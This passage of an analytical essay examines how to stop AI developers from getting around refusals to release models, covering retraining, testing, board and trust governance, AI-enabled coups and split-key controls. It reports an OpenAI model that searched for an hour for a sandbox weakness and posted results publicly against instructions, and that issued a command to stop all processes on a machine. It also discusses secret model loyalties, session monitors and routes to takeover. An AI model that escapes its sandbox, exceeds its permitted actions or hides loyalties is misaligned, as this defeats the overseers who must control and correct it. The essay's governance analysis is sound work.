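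A company that resubmits must address every deficiency in the FDA's letter, and its resubmission starts a new review. For minor changes, such as a new draft of the drug's label, the new review lasts two months. Before it begins, officials check only whether the company has responded to every point. They judge the quality of the responses during the review. If something is missing, the FDA tells the company that its response is incomplete. The company can also withdraw its application. Under the rule for biological products, which FindLaw reproduces, withdrawing doesn't prejudice a later submission.

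The FDA therefore reveals much more than a Last Judge would, and the company isn't limited to three tries. This is reasonable for drugs because a company can't train a drug to pass a trial. Often the drug stays the same, and the company repairs a factory, rewrites the label or supplies more evidence. But an AI developer usually changes the model, and the more precisely a refusal describes the test the model failed, the easier it is to train the model to pass that test and nothing else.

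### Retraining after a failure

AI developers have strong reasons to revise a rejected model instead of discarding it, because training a large model from scratch is slow and expensive. For example, OpenAI planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training after rejecting the model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

OpenAI has described one such revision in detail, for the long-running model that it stopped its staff from using in 2026. In one incident, the company had told the model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, its internal messaging service, but the experiment's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to keep it away from outside sites, and then posted the results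 publicly.

OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them. It built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

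This was a better second attempt than training the model until it passed the old tests, because OpenAI had identified at least one cause and added protection that didn't depend on the model behaving well. But both the new tests and the recreated situations came from failures OpenAI already knew about. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that if a model suddenly finds several surprising ways out of a sandbox, smarter models will find many more, even after the developer closes the known ones.

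OpenAI's grading also seems generous. One of its "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on one machine. The command happened to time out before it ran, so the lack of damage is not evidence that the model behaved safely. The weeks of use without a serious evasion are more reassuring, though only a limited group had access and the monitor could have missed something.

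OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what had to happen before the company could resume the research it paused that August. Staff reviewed the paused projects one by one, and some restarted under new controls. While its largest planned training run was on hold, OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Testing on a small run takes less compute and provides new evidence before a developer repeats something dangerous, although it may not reveal a problem that appears only in a large run.

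OpenAI also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. If its monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For the large run, the company asked for "more evidence of alignment" but didn't publish a result that the smaller runs had to reach, so outsiders can't check whether a decision to go ahead would meet the company's standard.

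### Keeping some tests out of training

A developer can use a test to improve a model or to check it, but a test used heavily for improvement becomes a poor check. Google's safety guidance for developers separates the two uses. Development evaluations take place throughout training and show whether a change has helped. A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations with strictly managed data, usually at the end of an important stage.

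Google has also tried testing a model without seeing the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot with several outside organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Normally, either the evaluators have to show the developer their questions or the developer has to give them the model's weights. In the pilot, a Gemini Flash Lite model answered the questions inside a sealed computing environment, where encryption kept the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

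Hiding the test questions makes it much harder to train a model on them, but doesn't make the test safe to reuse forever. If the developer learns the score each time, it can submit one revision after another and keep whichever scores best. A hidden test therefore also needs a limit on attempts or a supply of new questions.

Keeping every test out of training would be a mistake. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the 2025 post, points out that a developer has many imperfect measures of alignment and that ordinary training already uses some of them. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, and that the choice affects how well the developer can measure alignment and how much retraining the developer will have to do.

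*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* discusses a trade-off between rejecting fewer models and releasing fewer bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a developer's candidate models are bad, and that it has two tests that each pass every good model and miss 10 per cent of bad ones. Suppose also that the tests' mistakes are unrelated. If the developer uses both tests only as checks, about 1 per cent of the models it releases are bad, but it rejects 49.5 per cent of candidates. If training on one test raises the share of good candidates to 70 per cent but makes that test useless as a check, the developer rejects only 27 per cent of candidates, but about 4 per cent of releases are bad. It should keep both tests as checks if a bad release would do great harm, but might train on one if a bad release would be easy to withdraw.

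### Conditions for another attempt

A user who dislikes a paragraph can freely press "regenerate", because she can read the new one and little depends on it. But a doctor who reruns diagnostic software until its result matches her own diagnosis shouldn't treat the match as evidence that she is right. When the stakes are high, anyone who wants to rerun a rejected decision should have to meet some conditions, and we can use the example of the revised models to compare those conditions.

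The builders should know what caused the failure and make a change that addresses it. In the example, revision repaired half of the refused models and hid the flaw in the rest, so 27.5 per cent of releases were bad. If the builders understood the cause well enough to repair 90 per cent of the refused models, the figure would fall to 9.5 per cent. Training a model to remember its instructions addresses a cause of the bad behaviour, while teaching it to avoid the one action the reviewer noticed does not.

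The builders should also check the revised model with tests that played no part in the revision. Suppose only half of the repairs work, but a fresh test catches 90 per cent of the flaws the old one missed. The share of releases that are bad is then 9.1 per cent, as low as if the builders had started again. With both the better repairs and the fresh test, that share is about 5.7 per cent, and the chance of a good release is 90.5 per cent. Both figures are better than for the original attempt, so a rule that forbade all re-runs would be too strict.

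The Last Judge gives no reasons, so the condition about causes is hard to meet. This is why Yudkowsky's demand that programmers rethink their whole strategy after a refusal makes more sense. A completely new design is closer to an independent attempt, and is less likely to carry the old fault in a form that the judge won't notice.

The number of attempts allowed should be set before the first one, just as the number of interim analyses is set before a clinical trial begins. After a refusal, developers have already spent their money and may believe they are one small change away from success, so they will nearly always find a reason to try again. Attempts should be counted against the underlying base model for as long as the developer keeps training it, because a developer could reset a count tied to the model's name by renaming the model.

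A limit doesn't have to be permanent. It could require the builders to start over with a different approach after three refusals, which would also address the growing chance that the original approach is unsound.

Finally, anyone who relies on an approval should be able to find out how many refusals came before it, because the test result alone doesn't show this. In the example where the whole approach might be unsound, the chance that the model was bad was 23 per cent after a pass on the first try and 63 per cent after a pass on the fourth.

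The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in a database in July 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026), a guide from a company that sells services to the drug industry, covers 458 of them and notes that a refused drug may still win approval after one or more resubmissions. RSM's *Insights from FDA complete response letters* reports that the agency stopped releasing letters in April 2026, after an anonymous drug company petitioned against their publication, and later resumed. Companies had complained that the letters could expose confidential information. An AI developer would reveal much less if it published only the number of refusals and the kind of fault behind each one.

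## What changes when one developer controls both the system and the veto?

A limit on re-runs or a record of refusals achieves little if the developer can rewrite the rules after each refusal. A company that builds the system, appoints the reviewers and sets the rules can deploy a refused model without breaking any rule.

Suppose a safety committee of five must approve every new version, and in March it refuses one by three votes to two. The chief executive accepts the decision. In April the term of one of the three who refused ends, and he replaces her with someone more likely to approve. In May the research team makes a small change to the model, renames it and resubmits it with a report on the tests where it improved. By then the company has announced that it will retire the old version in June, so a second refusal would leave customers with no model. The committee approves the new version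 by three votes to two. If it had refused, the chief executive could have changed the policy to make its approval unnecessary, and the company's engineers would have kept using the model anyway.

### Precedents for these steps

Companies have taken steps like these, usually one at a time and often for ordinary business reasons. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to review decisions he was responsible for. He left the committee that September. At Anthropic, president Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent members, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies that a single holder controls. That holder is a trust that elects most of the directors, which limits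 what the committee can do.

A reviewer may also not hear about a release in time to object. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. In OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT used technology similar to what the company already sold, and few people there expected it to be a hit.

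OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5, which left customers with a worse fallback. After rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to train the model's base further, and it was selling a new version seven weeks later. Anthropic rewrote its policy to drop its pledge to pause. A model can also be in use while it is withheld from customers, as when an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face.

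These steps don't prove bad faith, since committee terms end, old models cost money to run, and a policy may need correcting. An outsider who sees only one of them can't tell whether the developer is evading a refusal. Several such steps soon after a refusal would be more suspicious, but only to an outsider who knew about the refusal.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the right to do so because the board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and no investor could outvote it. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors were leaving.

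The directors could remove Altman but couldn't control what happened next. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the work could have continued there, outside the board's authority. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. If the directors refused to reinstate Altman, they would be left with almost no staff, which was worse for them than having him back.

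The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive was only partly a test of a safety veto. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted their decision. Refusing one model is also a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees would have less reason to resign over it. But a board that reversed a release against the executives' wishes would still depend on the same employees to carry out its decision.

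Less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI gave its board explicit power to reverse releases. The Straits Times described this as another sign that the company was empowering its directors. The directors did gain formal power, but OpenAI had just overhauled the board because the previous one had dismissed Altman.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given an outside Oversight Board binding power over users' posts, though not over AI models. The board began hearing appeals in 2020. Its members include law professors, journalists and former politicians, and Meta pays for their work through a trust whose money it cannot take back. If the board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Meta only has to reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations.

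According to the board, Meta has carried out the board's rulings on individual posts. Meta's record on the recommendations is mixed. The board's annual report for 2022 counted 191 recommendations up to early April 2023, and found that Meta had fully or partly implemented about two-thirds of them or reported progress. This measure is generous because it includes changes that Meta had started but not finished.

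A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the two powers. In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company should remove a video in which Prime Minister Hun Sen threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined, so he could keep posting.

The board's binding power also reaches few cases. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and decided about a dozen cases. Like a radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report, the board can fix a single result, but it can't change the process that produced it unless Meta agrees.

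Meta has also controlled what the board knows and which rules it applies. In 2021 the board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board could still rule on individual posts, but under the new rules. It later said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

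### What Anthropic's trust can decide

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but it can't veto a model. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company and gave them a special share that lets them elect directors.

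Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, sets out the limits of this power. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but its share generally carries no other vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

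If the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider too dangerous, they can advise the board and leadership against it. Anthropic says giving such advice is part of the trust's role. If the company ignores them, they can replace the directors they elected, and the new majority can order the chief executive to hold the model back, or dismiss him if he refuses. This threat is powerful in a dispute that lasts for months but less useful when a release is days away, because the trustees would have to find new directors, who would then have to study the evidence before acting.

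Advance warning would help, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, describes a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Its examples do not include an ordinary product launch.

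In October 2026 the trust wasn't using all its power. It could fill four of the board's seven seats, but loops found that one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so he could have decided the matter if the two groups had disagreed about a model. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacancy.

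Other people may also be able to overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites statements by Anthropic and the trust's lawyers that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the share sale, and presumes it is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Under the October filing, the seven founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the general votes through a company they own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

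There is a case for allowing this, because trustees elect their own successors and could also go wrong. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. The events at OpenAI suggest that if employees hold the deciding votes, many would side with a popular chief executive, especially if a refusal would lower the value of their shares.

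### Several developers and several vetoes

A company with no rivals has one real advantage, which is that nobody else can release a model it vetoes. When there are several developers, each can veto only its own models. Suppose five developers have each built a similar dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

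Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this problem arises even when everyone wants what is best for everyone. If each person acts on her own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, because the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to go ahead, and the others' caution doesn't stop her.

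Requiring everyone's agreement reverses the problem. If five bodies must all approve a release, and each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of good models, together they will block 41 per cent of good models. The table compares these arrangements with a majority vote, assuming that each participant wrongly refuses 10 per cent of good models and wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

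| Who can release the model | Chance that a bad model comes out | Chance that nobody gets a good model |
|---|---|---|
| A single developer | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five developers | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five bodies, if all agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five bodies, if at least three agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A majority vote looks best, but it would require developers to accept the result when they lose. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that mistakes are unrelated. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will be wrong together, and every row of the table will match the first.

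Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Developers could follow it without a vote by each demanding stronger evidence. To cut the overall risk from 41 to 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its own rate of false approvals from 10 to about 2 per cent. In the bell-curve model of an overseer's judgement, with averages two standard deviations apart, this would raise each developer's false rejections from 24 to 51 per cent. The public would lose little, because all five would refuse the same good model only about 4 per cent of the time. But each developer would give up half of its sound releases and see a rival profit from many of them, so it would be strongly tempted to relax its standard.

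Conformity may also prevent useful things. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. A scientist or dissident who ignores the majority is sometimes right. This is a better argument for publishing an unpopular theory than for releasing a dangerous model, because people can reject a bad theory later but may not be able to undo the harm from a bad release.

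If a sole developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing each dangerous model and faces five separate decisions, its chance of wrongly releasing at least one is also 41 per cent. But it has more time to learn from each decision, since no competitor is forcing it to hurry.

Disagreements inside the company could still create a rush. Suppose four of its seven directors favour one design for a very powerful system, and they expect to lose a seat next year to someone who favours another. They think their own design has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and they value it at 100 if it works and 0 if it is flawed. They value the other design at 60. Launching now is worth 90 to them and waiting is worth 60, so they have reason to launch even though another year of testing might find the flaw.

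### When leaders no longer need people who can refuse

A developer's employees have an informal veto because the company can't work without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could take this veto away. People trying to seize control of a country have always needed many soldiers, officials, engineers and others to cooperate, and some coups have failed because these workers refused. If AI systems could do their work, a small group that controlled the systems could seize power without them.

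Suppose an unlawful project needs 50 employees, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the project has about an 8 per cent chance of going ahead (0.95⁵⁰). If AI does most of the work and the project needs only three employees, the chance rises to 86 per cent, even though each employee is as likely to refuse as before.

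Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the institution they run. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which might survive tests and pass to later models it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks, while everyone who might resist has weaker tools.

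One reply is that a company's chief executive would still need electricity, banks and the tolerance of a government with an army. That dependence makes a takeover by a company alone hard to imagine today, but it is less reassuring if armed forces come to rely on the company's systems, or if the person seizing power already leads the government.

AI systems might also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse such requests and to let outsiders check for secret loyalties. But a developer that can train a model to refuse can usually train it to stop refusing, and OpenAI already makes variants that almost never refuse so that it can test them. Refusing an owner's orders is also hard to combine with corrigibility, which means accepting human correction. The model would have to tell an illegal order from a legitimate correction, and a mistake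 could leave its overseers unable to fix it.

People also disagree about whether a human takeover would at least make an AI takeover less likely. In the online discussion of the report, one participant says that if AI systems seized a country for someone and then handed over power, that would be evidence that they did as they were told. But they expect an attempted coup to make it easier for disobedient systems to take control for themselves, since the coup's leaders would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to check it. This seems right, because any group large enough to supervise the systems properly would also be large enough to include someone who might expose the plot.

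Having more developers would weaken any one group's control but would also bring back the problem of the least cautious developer. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving several independent groups access to powerful systems, which would avoid part of this trade-off. For example, a legislature or court could use a company's best model to examine the company's conduct without being able to train or release a model of its own.

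### Outside appointment, split keys and public records

Outside appointment would stop the chief executive in the March example from replacing a reviewer who had voted against him. It works best if the outsiders also control the reviewers' pay and terms of office. But it would not prevent the selective test report or the withdrawal of the old model, and Meta's board had many outside members when it complained about cross-check. Trustees who elect one another may lose touch with the public, while a government that appoints every reviewer could use them to gain control of the technology. Embedded evaluators have a related weakness if the developer decides whether to renew their contracts. The contributors' vote in Arbital's procedure has one too, because the people who approve the plan are those who paid for or built the system.

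A company could make it physically harder to ignore a refusal by encrypting the model's weights and dividing the key among several people. The model could then run only if enough of them cooperated. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, any two points reveal the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. More complicated curves require more points.

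The number of keys needed to unlock the model makes a large difference. Suppose the company holds two of five keys and three outsiders hold one each. If any three keys unlock the model, the company needs only one outsider to agree. If each outsider wrongly approves a bad model 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will approve it 27 per cent of the time. If the lock takes four keys, the company needs two outsiders, and at least two will approve a bad model 2.8 per cent of the time. The outsiders then can't run the model without the company, because they have only three keys.

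Split keys alone don't stop a developer from keeping a copy of the unencrypted weights, which it has while it trains the model. The lock therefore works only if the computers block any model that the key holders haven't unlocked, and if someone other than the developer controls that restriction. The restriction would also have to cover the computers used by the company's own engineers, who could otherwise keep using a refused model. At the first bank, the reviewer's veto was binding because the computers enforced it, but it would have had little force if the head of lending could have reprogrammed them.

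Public records of refusals can't stop a release, but they would expose nearly every step in the March example. A useful record would give the date and vote, identify the base model even if its name changes, and list later changes to the committee, the policy and the old version's retirement date. The reviewers should publish it themselves, because a developer that wants to hide a refusal could leave it out. The reviewers could withhold technical details that would help an attacker. The public can check how often Meta follows its board's advice because the board publishes its recommendations and Meta must answer them.

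A record is the cheapest of these remedies and the easiest to start with, since it doesn't require new hardware or a new owner. But it works only if someone outside the company can and will act on it. A regulator with the power to suspend a model would have reason to investigate a suspicious series of changes before the release. If nobody outside the company has such a power, readers of the record could only watch the developer overrule its reviewers, so outside appointment and split keys are worth their extra cost for the most dangerous models.
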